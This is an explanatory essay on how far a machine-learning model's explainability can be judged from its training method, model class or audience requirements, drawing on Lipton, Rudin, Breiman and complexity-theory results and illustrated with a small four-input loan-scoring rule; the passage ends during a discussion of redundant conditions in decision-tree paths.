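# Judging a learned model's explainability from its procedure and from what an application requires

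## What it means to judge explainability from a procedure

In machine learning, a training program derives a decision rule from data, so a programmer doesn't have to write it. The program takes thousands of past cases with their outcomes and fits a model to them. Banks, for example, train models on records of past borrowers to score new loan applicants. Some of these models are a short list of weights that a clerk could apply by hand. Others contain millions of numbers, and even the people who built them struggle to say why an applicant got a particular score. Explainability is roughly the property that seems to distinguish the first kind of model from the second.

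People usually attribute differences in explainability to the method. They say that decision trees are explainable and neural networks aren't. If this were right, a bank could tell whether a model would be explainable from a description of the method, before training anything. Whether it is right depends partly on who wants the explanation.

An explainability requirement is what a particular person must be able to learn about a model or its decisions for a particular use. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Broniatowski (2021) wants every designer to ask, "Explainable or interpretable for whom?" When a bank uses a model to refuse a loan, four parties have different requirements. The applicant wants to know why the bank refused her and what she could change. The loan officer wants to see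 whether the refusal makes sense, and needs something to tell her. The bank's validator, a reviewer independent of the team that built the model, cares less about this applicant than about how the model treats everybody. The supervisor, the public authority that oversees the bank, wants to know whether the bank understands its own model well enough to answer for it. A model that meets one of these requirements may not meet the others.

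### Three things called "the procedure"

The word "procedure" can mean the training algorithm (the steps that turn past cases into a model), the form of model those steps produce (such as a tree of questions or a table of weights), or the steps the finished model runs on one applicant. A learning method is a training algorithm together with the form of model it produces. A model class is all the models of one form, and a trained model is the model that one run of a learning method produces from one set of data.

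Researchers blur these senses, sometimes by giving them the same name. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, uses "algorithmic transparency" for an understanding of the training algorithm, such as whether one can prove that it will settle on a unique solution. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses the same phrase for the steps a trained model takes to reach an output. Its example is the nearest-neighbour method, which finds the past case most similar to the new one and copies its label. A widely cited survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), acknowledges that the term "can be seen in different ways". Two papers can therefore both call a model algorithmically transparent, but in different senses. The same ambiguity arises in law, since the EU's Court of Justice has held that people have a right to an explanation of the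 "procedure and principles actually applied" in an automated decision.

The training algorithm and the trained model come apart most visibly in neural networks. The usual way to train one is stochastic gradient descent. The program starts with random weights, runs a small batch of past cases through the network and measures the error *E*. It then works out, for every weight *w*, how fast the error would rise if that weight rose, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

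*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*E*/∂*w*

Here η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step many thousands of times, and that is more or less the whole algorithm. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first machine-learning class often have to write the central part of it themselves. However, nobody can survey all the weights in the resulting network and see what they jointly do, even though anyone with access can look up the value of any one of them.

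There is some disagreement about whether even the training algorithm is transparent. *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (2019) counts it as typically transparent, because stochastic gradient descent is easy to write down, but also lists the method among the approximations that can obscure how a program reached its particular solution. Lipton was more critical, writing that we can prove training converges to a unique solution for linear models, but that for deep networks we don't understand why the procedure works and can't guarantee in advance that it will work on a new problem. These positions are compatible, because an algorithm can be easy to write down even when its results are hard to predict.

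The same update rule also trains readable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient descent to train logistic regression, a standard tool for credit scoring. Gradient descent produces four weights and a constant for a logistic regression with four inputs, and ten million numbers for a network with ten million weights. The training algorithm in the narrow sense therefore can't explain why one model is more readable than the other.

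A training algorithm that is harder to explain can even produce a more readable model. The standard greedy algorithm for growing a decision tree picks the question that best separates good loans from bad ones, splits the cases by the answer, and repeats within each group. A newer method, Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees, takes much longer to explain. It searches for a provably optimal small tree and uses mathematical bounds to discard candidates. Billa and colleagues ran both methods on their 79 classification datasets. The optimal trees were clearly smaller and only slightly less accurate, but took roughly a hundred times as long to train.

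The learning method still matters. According to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, an algorithm meant to produce interpretable models has to restrict its search to them, for example by capping their size. Billa and colleagues capped their greedy trees at a depth of six, so anyone could know before seeing the data that no case would face more than six questions and that no tree would have more than 64 leaves. A tree learned without a cap could exceed either limit.

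Which sense matters also depends on who is asking. In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020), explanations of the learning phase concern the algorithm's objective and the quality of its training data, while the mechanics of the optimization may not need explaining. A supervisor may well want to know that a lender trained its model to minimize missed defaults rather than to maximize fee income. A loan applicant can do nothing with the gradient formula, and the reasons for the decision on her loan have to come from the trained model.

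### Five kinds of model

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results: score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*. For a yes-or-no decision, the bank compares the score with a threshold or, in logistic regression, first converts it into a probability. People interpret the model by reading its weights. Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. But each weight describes the effect of its input only while all the other inputs stay fixed. *Scope of Interpretability*, another textbook chapter, gives the example of a house-price model with a negative weight for the number of rooms. The weight is negative because the model already includes floor area, and buyers in that market prefer a few big rooms to many small ones.

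A decision tree is a branching series of questions. Each case starts at the top, follows the branch that matches each answer, and stops at a leaf, which holds the decision. The explanation of a single decision is the list of questions and answers along its path. Lipton noticed that this path may stay short while the whole tree becomes enormous. With yes/no questions, a tree of depth *d* can have 2^*d* leaves, so a tree with twenty questions per applicant can have more than a million leaves. Each applicant's path is still easy to follow, but a validator has to deal with all the leaves.

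An ensemble combines the outputs of many smaller models, usually trees. A random forest trains perhaps several hundred trees, each on a random sample of the data, and takes a vote or an average. Boosting trains small trees one after another, each to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. A patient person can trace any single tree, but the combination is hard to follow because hundreds of paths each contribute a little. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) places random forests among the models that remain "intelligible", in that one could in principle work out what each relationship between the elements means, even though the overall logic is too extensive for anyone to grasp.

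A generalized additive model also adds up one contribution per input, but replaces the fixed weight with a curve: score = *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …. The curve for debt might stay flat up to some level and then fall steeply, which no single weight could express. A reader can plot each curve and inspect it alone, though the computation behind it may be elaborate. Explainable Boosting Machines, a popular variant, build their curves by boosting and can add terms for pairs of inputs, but the validator still looks at a set of graphs.

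A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers, and a deep network has several such layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a nonlinear function and passes the result on. One prediction can involve millions of multiplications, and *Methods Overview* states that humans have no chance of following the exact route from input to output. The weights are also hard to interpret. In a linear model, the weight on income applies to income, but a weight in the middle of a network applies to an intermediate quantity that was learned in training and whose meaning nobody has specified.

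### Interpretability, explainability and kinds of explanation

Many computer scientists use "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. Official bodies tend to separate them but disagree about which is which. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) define interpretability as how far a human can understand a model's inner workings, and explainability as how far someone can explain its output to a human. They link interpretability to "how" and explainability to "why". NIST's framework for managing AI risks, *AI RMF 1.0*, does the reverse, linking explainability to the mechanism ("how") and interpretability to what the output means for the system's purpose ("why"). An earlier document from the international standards bodies, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020),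 is closer to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. It treats interpretability as understanding how the underlying technology works, and explainability as understanding how the system came to a given result.

Broniatowski illustrates the rationale for NIST's choice with a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's software detected an irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs a mechanic. In this usage, an explanation is technical and mostly helps engineers. The distinction is sensible, but the labels are unfortunate, because a bank that promises its supervisor an "interpretable" model may have promised either a readable mechanism or merely an output that makes sense in context. A later document, ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), notes "a certain terminological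 inconsistency" in the field, adopts explainability as the umbrella term, and ties it to "a given human audience".

From here on, interpretability means how far a person can understand how the model itself works. Explainability means how far someone can explain the model's outputs to a given person, from the model alone or with added tools. Both are matters of degree. When a supervisor asks whether a model is explainable, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect that the answer will often be "yes, to a certain extent", and that the threshold will depend on the context and on what the assessor requires.

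Interpretability can apply to the whole model or to its parts. Under Lipton's strictest version, a model is interpretable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. His looser version requires only that each input, parameter and calculation make sense separately. A linear model with three hundred inputs fails the strictest version but may meet the looser one. Experimenters use a test related to the strictest version, called forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and predicts the model's output.

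Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that individual customers mostly need local explanations, and that developers, validators and regulators care more about global ones.

When a model is too complicated to serve as its own explanation, a separate technique can compute a post-hoc explanation after training. One common type, feature attribution, scores how much each input contributed to the output. For example, an insurer might tell a customer that driving history accounted for 40% of the premium. Another type, the counterfactual explanation, states which changes to the input would have changed the decision, such as "your mortgage would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower". Because a separate technique produces these explanations, one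 has to ask how faithful they are, meaning how accurately they reflect what the model computed. Models that explain themselves are not sharply separated from post-hoc methods. *Methods Overview* observes that multiplying each input of a linear model by its weight and subtracting the average effect gives Shapley values, which most people consider post-hoc.

### A loan rule small enough to check by hand

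Suppose a bank's trained model takes four yes/no facts as input and gives points for each "yes": 4 for no past default, 3 for a high income, 2 for a stable job and 1 for owning a home. The bank approves the loan at 6 points or more. One applicant has never defaulted and owns her home, but has neither a high income nor a stable job. She scores 4 + 1 = 5, so the bank refuses the loan.

This decision tree computes the same rule:

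- Is the applicant's record free of defaults?
  - Yes: is the income high?
    - Yes: approve.
    - No: is the job stable?
      - Yes: approve.
      - No: refuse.
  - No: is the income high?
    - No: refuse.
    - Yes: is the job stable?
      - No: refuse.
      - Yes: does the applicant own a home?
        - Yes: approve.
        - No: refuse.

Four yes/no facts allow sixteen kinds of applicant. The points and the tree agree on all of them, approving seven and refusing nine. The tree has six questions and seven leaves, and each leaf amounts to one rule. According to the cognitive-load theory that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, a person can take in about seven rules.

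The steps on a single case are different, however. The points system looks up all four facts about the applicant and adds up the points. The tree checks three (record, income and job) and stops before reaching home ownership. If she asks whether owning a home counted, the answer is that it earned her one point under the points system, but the tree did not check it. The counterfactuals are the same for both. With a stable job she would have scored 7, with a high income 8, and either would have got her the loan, however the bank stores the rule. One function can have many implementations, which philosophers call multiple realizability. *Contextual Trust* (2023) gives this as the reason why it is hard to infer the structure that carries out a function from the function alone.

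The rule is also hard to classify. It is a linear model with a threshold, and also a generalized additive model in which each curve has only two points. The bank could also compute it with an ensemble, by adding up the outputs of four one-question trees, or with a single neural-network unit that has these weights and a threshold function. Counting the tree, the rule fits all five model classes. Nobody could tell from the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 which training algorithm found them, or whether a committee of loan officers made them up.

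Two questions remain. How much can we learn from the procedure, in each of its three senses, about whether people can understand a trained model or get explanations of its decisions? And how does that compare with what the applicant, the loan officer, the validator and the supervisor each need to learn?

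## The case for ranking learning methods by explainability, and the objections

People who want to judge explainability from the learning method often rely on a chart that plots predictive accuracy against explainability. It shows deep neural networks as the most accurate and least explainable, decision trees or linear models as the reverse, and other methods in between. If the chart is right, a bank can choose its trade-off between accuracy and explainability before it trains a model.

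### Where the chart came from

The statistician Leo Breiman helped design CART, a standard greedy algorithm for growing decision trees, and later developed random forests. Breiman (2001) gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave random forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. Forests got the F because he considered untangling a vote among a hundred trees a Herculean task.

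He had data for the prediction grades, since forests made fewer errors than single trees on all ten datasets he compared. The interpretability grades came from experience. He had once shown a large tree to a meeting of Colorado judges to explain delays in criminal trials. One of its questions singled out a "District N", and at least one judge understood that branch, remarking afterwards that he'd known those guys were dragging their feet.

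The chart is best known from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. David Gunning presented a version to potential applicants for funding in August 2016, in slides titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, and marked the explainability axis "notional". In *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, published in summer 2019, Gunning and Aha applied the same word to the whole graph and wrote only that the most accurate methods are "often" the least explainable. DARPA wanted to fund techniques that would make accurate models more explainable, and used the chart to illustrate the problem rather than to report a measurement.

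The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, by Arrieta and colleagues, has the same main title as Gunning's slides and contains another version of the chart. They called their version tentative and said earlier work had inspired it. They also thought the trade-off depends on conditions that aren't shown in the chart. It appears when the relationship to be learned is complicated, the data cover a wide range of values, and there are enough data to train a complex model. When the data are well structured and the inputs are good, they didn't expect the more complex model to be more accurate.

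Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, collected the published charts and merged them. The merged order, from least to most explainable, is deep neural networks, ensembles, support vector machines (which separate two classes by the boundary with the widest margin), decision trees and linear regression. The close agreement among the charts isn't strong evidence for this order, because some of them copy others. They also differ on which method is most explainable, with decision trees in that position in Gunning and Aha's chart and linear regression in the merged one. Herm and colleagues called all the charts "subjective classifications" that nobody had validated on real data or with users. When they asked users to rate models, the explainability ratings fell much more abruptly than the charts suggest.

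The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued more bluntly in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that the DARPA chart isn't a "real" figure, since it isn't based on data and neither axis has units. She also asked whether anyone would think it fair to compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

Even with units on both axes, a method may not belong at a single point. A decision tree can have seven leaves or a million, and nobody would give both trees the same score for explainability.

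### Three kinds of transparency

Ranking methods on a single axis also assumes that there is one way to understand a model. Lipton distinguishes three. His strict test, *simulatability*, is whether a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. A looser one, *decomposability*, is whether each part makes sense separately. His third, *algorithmic transparency*, concerns the training algorithm.

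Algorithmic transparency is the only kind of transparency we can judge from the learning method alone, because a proof about training also applies to datasets that nobody has collected yet. But algorithmic transparency doesn't explain individual decisions.

We usually need to see the trained model to judge its simulatability, which depends on its size. Lipton admits that "reasonable time" is subjective, but thinks that human limits keep the ambiguity within several orders of magnitude, so a person couldn't simulate a million-leaf tree in a reasonable time under any reading of the phrase. He concludes that linear models, rule lists and trees aren't intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep tree or a linear model with very many inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network. We can judge simulatability from the learning method alone only if the method limits the model's size,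 for example by capping a tree's depth.

Decomposability falls between these. The form of a generalized additive model guarantees one curve per input, whatever the data. Whether the curve means anything depends on the inputs, which the bank chooses when it prepares its data. A curve for "income" is more useful to a validator than one for "component 7". Weights can also mislead, as the one on rooms did in the house-price model. Lipton notes that in a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can change sign depending on whether the inputs include old age or infancy.

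Arrieta and colleagues turned the three kinds of transparency into nested levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The levels nest only under their own definitions. Under Lipton's, a person could simulate a model with four inputs labelled A to D without knowing what the inputs stand for, and could simulate a tiny neural network although nobody can prove much about its training. Arrieta and colleagues then sorted methods by level. A tree can drop from simulatable to decomposable to only algorithmically transparent as it grows, but tree ensembles, support vector machines and multi-layer networks don't count as transparent at any size. Under this scheme, the ensemble of four one-question trees that could store the small loan rule is opaque, while a tree with ten thousand leaves is still algorithmically transparent.

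Billa and colleagues still sort models by method, labelling trees simulatable, linear and additive models decomposable, and nearest-neighbour models algorithmically transparent. But they decline to compare interpretability across model classes because, they say, nobody can do so consistently and objectively. Within a class, they use structural proxies for interpretability, such as the size of a tree or the sparsity of a linear model. If they are right, methods can't yet be ranked along the chart's horizontal axis.

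### Rudin's argument for models that explain themselves

Rudin rejects the chart, but she gives the best reason for caring which kind of model a bank uses. She usually calls a model interpretable if its form is constrained so that people in the field can use it, as with a short list of rules, a scoring system with whole-number points, or an additive model. Such a model is an exact explanation of its own decisions, because the explanation is the same calculation that produced them.

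A post-hoc explanation of a black box (a model too complicated to follow, or one whose owner keeps it secret) can't offer this. Call the black box *f* and the explanation *g*, and suppose that *g* is simple enough to understand. There are two cases:

- If *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every possible input *x*, the bank can discard *f* and use *g*.
- If no understandable model matches *f* everywhere, then for every *g* there is at least one *x* with *g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*).

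Either the explanation is wrong somewhere or the black box is unnecessary, because the explanation could replace it. Rudin adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, so a person who can't tell whether her case is in that 10% has no good reason to trust it.

Matching a model's outputs isn't enough to explain it either. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and claimed on that basis that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks the inference was unsound. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can closely imitate one that doesn't use it. Similarly, the two versions of the small loan rule agree on every applicant, but only the points system took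 the refused applicant's home into account.

The argument is strong against an explanation that stands in for the whole model, but much weaker against one that makes a narrow claim. If the bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with $5,000 less debt, it can check this by running the model again with the lower figure, and the statement can be exactly true of a network with ten million weights. Rudin's complaint about counterfactuals concerns their usefulness and has little to do with faithfulness. There are usually several, and the bank doesn't know whether this applicant would find it easier to pay off debt or to get a better-paid job. A readable model helps with this, since the applicant or her adviser can look through the options.

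Readable models might still be a poor choice if they were much less accurate. Rudin says they generally aren't when the data form a table of meaningful inputs, such as a credit history. The organisers of a 2018 FICO competition told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. An interpretable additive model won a prize anyway, and she reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the explained black boxes.

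Her explanation starts from an observation of Breiman's. He pointed out that one can choose five inputs out of thirty in about 140,000 ways, and that many of the resulting linear models will have almost the same error. He named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin uses it against his claim that accuracy requires complexity:

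1. Outcomes such as loan defaults are noisy, in that two people with identical records may behave differently.
2. Noise makes complex models do worse on new cases, which pushes the analyst towards a simpler range of models.
3. Within that range, a larger share of the models are about equally good.
4. Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones closely, so a large set of good models probably includes some simple ones.

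The conclusion is only probable because the last step depends on how well the simple functions approximate the others. Rudin also limits the argument to noisy problems. She grants that complex networks dominate image recognition and language, which she classes as non-noisy because a picture of a chair is always a picture of a chair. Her claim therefore applies only to certain kinds of data, and the chart has no axis for the kind of data.

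She also points out a confusion in Breiman that the chart repeats. His B for prediction was a grade for the greedy CART algorithm, so it doesn't imply that no accurate small tree exists. "Decision trees" names a model class, but a point on an accuracy axis can only come from a particular learning method.

### Objections and replies

Lipton's point about size seems to weaken the case for trees and linear models. A bank that buys a decision tree may get one with thousands of nodes. A linear model may match a neural network's performance only after engineers have turned the raw inputs into complicated features, and its weights then apply to quantities that nobody outside the team understands. Lipton notes that the network's inputs may be more meaningful because it works on raw data.

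Rudin can accept most of this, because she never defended trees of any size. She complains herself that greedy algorithms may use 200 conditions where five would do. Her remedy is to put size into the learning method, by searching for the model that minimizes

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of leaves).

With λ = 0.01, the method adds a leaf only if that lowers the error by at least one percentage point. For a yes-or-no outcome, this limits the tree's size before anyone has seen the data. A single-leaf tree that predicts the more common answer is wrong at most half the time, so its score, the error plus 0.01 per leaf, is at most 0.51. The best tree's score can't be higher, which limits it to 51 leaves. Finding that tree is a hard search problem. The reply also changes the claim, because the good grade now applies to a particular learning method rather than to trees in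 general, and it doesn't address obscure inputs, which come from the preparation of the data.

A big model can also give short explanations. Rudin describes a rule that refuses a loan if any one of several hundred conditions holds, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". The bank only has to show the applicant the condition she met. As with the paths through a deep tree, this helps the applicant but not the validator.

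Even an exact explanation may be less informative than it looks. When Breiman removed 2 or 3% of his training data at random, he could get a very different tree with nearly the same error. A loan applicant could therefore receive a faithful explanation of her refusal, even though leaving a few past borrowers out of the data would have changed the reason or the decision itself. Rudin regards this instability as an advantage, because experts can choose whichever of the accurate trees makes the most sense to them. That choice helps the bank, but the applicant may want to know why it chose the tree that refused her.

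Zhou and Danks object to the idea that a model has a degree of interpretability. Corrêa de Araújo, de Almeida Maia and Pedrini (2025) report in *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* that Zhou and Danks consider interpretability relative to an audience, such as engineers, users or the people a decision affects. Each audience has its own goals, and one has to measure interpretability against those goals, but no clear criteria for doing so exist yet. Arrieta and colleagues likewise define explainability for "a certain audience", and say that even logistic regression may need added visual aids for people who aren't experts. Presentation is not part of the learning method, but it made a large difference in a study they cite, where people estimated outcomes correctly 10% of the time from probabilities and 46% of the time from natural frequencies,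 meaning counts such as 3 in 100.

Rudin agrees that interpretability depends on the field, so she doesn't really disagree with Zhou and Danks here. This dependence is a problem for the chart, though perhaps not a fatal one, because some comparisons should come out the same for every audience. It is hard to think of a reader who would find a tree easier to understand after it grew from seven leaves to seven hundred. Audience matters more when the models differ in kind, for example when a validator has to choose between twelve curves and a forty-leaf tree.

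A more radical objection is that the concept is too unclear to rank anything by. Lipton observed that papers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word. He wrote that either everybody agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". He favoured the second explanation, but his remedy is fairly mild. He asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to fix a definition and show that the model meets it. Rudin compares interpretability with predictive performance, which also has many measures that suit different fields, and analysts deal with this by stating which one they used.

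Learning methods can still be ranked on each aspect of explainability separately, but the rankings can differ. Linear models clearly beat deep networks on algorithmic transparency, but they can lose on decomposability if their inputs are heavily engineered. Lipton even gives networks the advantage for some post-hoc explanations, because they learn internal representations that people can visualize. Someone who wants a single ranking must decide how much each aspect counts, which can't be determined from the learning method.

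Another objection is that tested reliability may matter more than explanation. A patient, for example, might reasonably prefer a more accurate diagnosis to a better-explained one. Lipton notes that if trusting a model just means being confident that it will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model should be demonstrably trustworthy, and interpretability would serve no purpose. He also warns that the short-term aim of winning doctors' trust with transparent models could conflict with the longer-term aim of improving health care.

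The usual reply is that testing measures a model's accuracy only under conditions like those of the test. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This matched the records because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have received less of it. More testing on the same records would not have revealed the problem, but a doctor who could see that asthma lowered the score might well have questioned it.

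Rudin also warns of data-entry errors. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, independently of one another, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. Testing on clean data won't reveal these mistakes, and nobody can check a score by hand because the formula is secret.

Still, these examples don't show that every use needs a readable model. A trial under real conditions could also have exposed the pneumonia problem, though it might have harmed patients. The reliability argument is strongest where errors show up quickly and nobody has to justify individual decisions, and weakest for the refused applicant. Knowing that the model is right 95% of the time doesn't help her understand the decision in her own case.

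### What proofs, measurements and experiments could check

The chart implies that methods rank in the same order on every dataset. Benchmarks can test whether the accuracy ranking holds. The explainability ranking holds only if people understand trees better than ensembles, whatever the sizes involved. Gunning and Aha accepted that nobody can score explainability automatically, and called for experiments that measure users' satisfaction, their mental picture of the system, their performance on a task, and whether they trust the system when they should.

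If Lipton is right, size should often matter more than model class, and people should predict the outputs of a compact network better than those of a deep tree. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a survey that could be adapted to test this. The survey measured simulatability with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability with questions about how the formula behaves as one variable moves within an interval. If interpretability is several things, scores on the two kinds of question should sometimes diverge. Zhou and Danks would also expect the ranking of models to change with the audience and the task.

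Rudin's view is the easiest to test by measurement. If she is right, a careful search on noisy tabular data should find a small model about as accurate as the best black box, and any gap should be larger where there is less noise. In 2018 she wrote that she hadn't yet come across a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, so a clear example would count against her view. Someone who puts tested reliability first should expect that reading a model will rarely reveal a serious fault that good testing missed. Teams could check this by planting faults in models, then having one group inspect the models while another only tests them.

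Some of the dispute can be settled by proof. A bank might tell an applicant that it would refuse anyone with her income and record, whatever the other inputs were. For a given model, this statement is either true or false. Mathematicians can work out how much computation it takes to find the shortest true statement of this kind for a decision tree, a linear model or a neural network, and whether the type of model matters.

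## What complexity theory proves about explaining different kinds of model

For some models, a computer can determine almost instantly whether the bank would refuse everyone with a certain income and record. For others, every known method can take impractically long. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) used this difference to define interpretability in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. For a given question about a model's decisions, they call one class of models more interpretable than another if the question is computationally easier to answer for the first class.

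Barceló and colleagues wanted to know whether claims such as "linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks" have a provable counterpart. Their definition measures how much computation it takes to find an explanation and leaves out whether a person understands it. They don't claim that it is the right notion of interpretability, but it applies to a whole model class, so the results hold before a bank has trained a model.

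### Easy questions, hard questions and counting

Complexity theory classifies questions by how fast the work of answering them grows with the size of the problem, which here includes the size of the model. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of that size, such as the square. For a model with 30 yes/no inputs, the square of the number of inputs is 900, while the number of possible input combinations is 2^30, or about a billion. With 60 inputs, the square is 3,600, but the number of combinations is about a billion billion.

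NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time, even if finding that evidence seems to take much longer. "Could this applicant get the loan by changing at most five answers?" is in NP because a computer can check a proposed set of changes by running the model again. The hardest questions in NP are called NP-complete, and a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every question in NP. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check evidence for a "no", such as a counterexample, in polynomial time.

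Solving a counting problem means finding how many solutions there are, not just whether there is one. The hardest of these problems are called #P-complete, and researchers widely believe they are harder than NP-complete problems.

Barceló and colleagues call one model class strictly more interpretable than another only if the question falls into an easier complexity class for the first than for the second. Their comparisons therefore assume that the complexity classes differ, and in particular that P ≠ NP, meaning that no polynomial-time method solves NP-complete questions. They describe this as strongly believed.

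### Four questions about one refused applicant

The small loan rule gives applicants 4 points for having no defaults, 3 for a high income, 2 for a stable job and 1 for owning a home, and approves those who score at least 6. The refused applicant has no defaults and owns a home, so she scored 5.

The *minimum change* is the smallest number of inputs that must change to alter the decision. For her it is one, since either a high income or a stable job would have been enough. This is a counterfactual explanation that measures distance by the number of changed inputs.

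A *sufficient reason* is a set of facts about the applicant that settles the decision whatever the other facts are. Low income and no stable job together form one, because an applicant with both can score at most 4 + 1 = 5. Neither fact is enough alone, because someone with a low income can still reach 7 and someone without a stable job can reach 8. The *smallest sufficient reason* for her refusal therefore contains two facts.

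*Checking a sufficient reason* is a more modest task, in which somebody proposes the facts and the computer only has to check whether they are enough to guarantee the decision. Suppose the loan officer says the applicant's low income was reason enough to refuse the loan. The check fails, because another applicant with the same income, a clean record and a stable job scores 6 and gets the loan.

*Counting completions* means fixing some of the inputs and counting how many of the remaining cases the model approves. With low income fixed, the other three inputs leave eight cases. The rule approves two of them, both with a clean record and a stable job. If all eight cases were equally common, a quarter of low-income applicants would get the loan.

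All four answers depend only on which applicants the model approves, so they are the same for the points and the tree, and only the work needed to find them differs.

### Trees, linear models and neural networks

Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard each question is to answer for models with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output. Their class of trees also includes diagrams whose branches can merge, as long as no path tests the same input twice.

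| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | harder than NP (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Checking a sufficient reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

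All four questions are easier to answer for trees than for networks. Three are easier for linear models than for networks, and counting is equally hard for both. Neither trees nor linear models are easier overall, since finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for linear models and counting is easier for trees. The published charts rank one of these two above the other, but the complexity results don't support either order.

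The first three questions are easy to answer for linear models because each input contributes to the score separately. For the refused applicant, changing her answer on income would add 3 points and changing her answer on her job would add 2, while changing either of the others would lower her score. To find the minimum change, the computer makes the changes that add the most points first, until the score reaches 6. To find the smallest sufficient reason, it fixes facts in the same order until no combination of the others can bring the score to 6. The best possible score is 7 with income fixed and 5 with both income and job fixed, so the computer can stop after fixing those two.

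In a tree, the difficulty of the smallest sufficient reason comes from the approving leaves. The reason has to block every one of them. The loan tree has three:

- The leaf for a clean record and a high income is blocked only by her low income.
- The leaf for a clean record, a low income and a stable job is blocked only by her lack of a stable job.
- The leaf for a past default, a high income, a stable job and a home is blocked by her record, her income or her job.

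Her income and job together block all three leaves. This is easy to see with so few leaves, but choosing the fewest facts that block thousands of them is a hard combinatorial problem. The same list gives the changes that would get her the loan, because the facts that block a leaf are the ones she would have to change to reach it. The minimum change is easy to find for trees because it is the shortest entry in the list.

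Counting is easy for trees too. Only one approving leaf is compatible with a low income, and it leaves home ownership open, so it accounts for two cases. A linear model has no leaves to add up, so the computer has to work out how many combinations of weights reach the threshold. This is #P-complete if the weights can have many digits. It is easy with small whole-number points like 4, 3, 2 and 1, because the computer can keep a table of how many combinations give each total. Barceló and colleagues show that, for any linear model, an efficient algorithm can approximate the count to within any chosen percentage. Neither small weights nor approximation makes counting easy for neural networks in general.

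Neural networks are hard to explain because they can compute any logical formula. With the common activation function that replaces negative results with zero, a unit with weight −1 and constant 1 reverses a yes/no input. A unit that adds up *n* such inputs and subtracts *n* − 1 outputs 1 (yes) only if all of them are yes. Combining such units can encode any logic puzzle in a network, so answering a question about the network's decisions may require solving the puzzle. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is especially hard because there are exponentially many sets of facts to consider, and checking whether even one of them is sufficient is coNP-complete.

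A finer analysis gives some support to the idea that depth makes networks harder to explain. For the minimum change, Barceló and colleagues proved that networks with 6 layers are strictly more interpretable than networks with 36, assuming a limit on the length of the weights and a further conjecture about complexity classes. The theorem compares widely separated depths, so it doesn't show whether 7-layer networks are harder to explain than 6-layer ones.

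### Tree paths that list too much

For the refused applicant, the path through the tree lists a clean record, a low income and no stable job, although the last two alone are enough to refuse her. Including the clean record is also confusing, since it is in her favour.

Five of the seven paths in the loan tree contain at least one unnecessary condition. The worst is the path for an applicant with a past default, a high income, a stable job and no home. It has four conditions, but the default and the lack of a home limit him to 5 points whatever his income and job.

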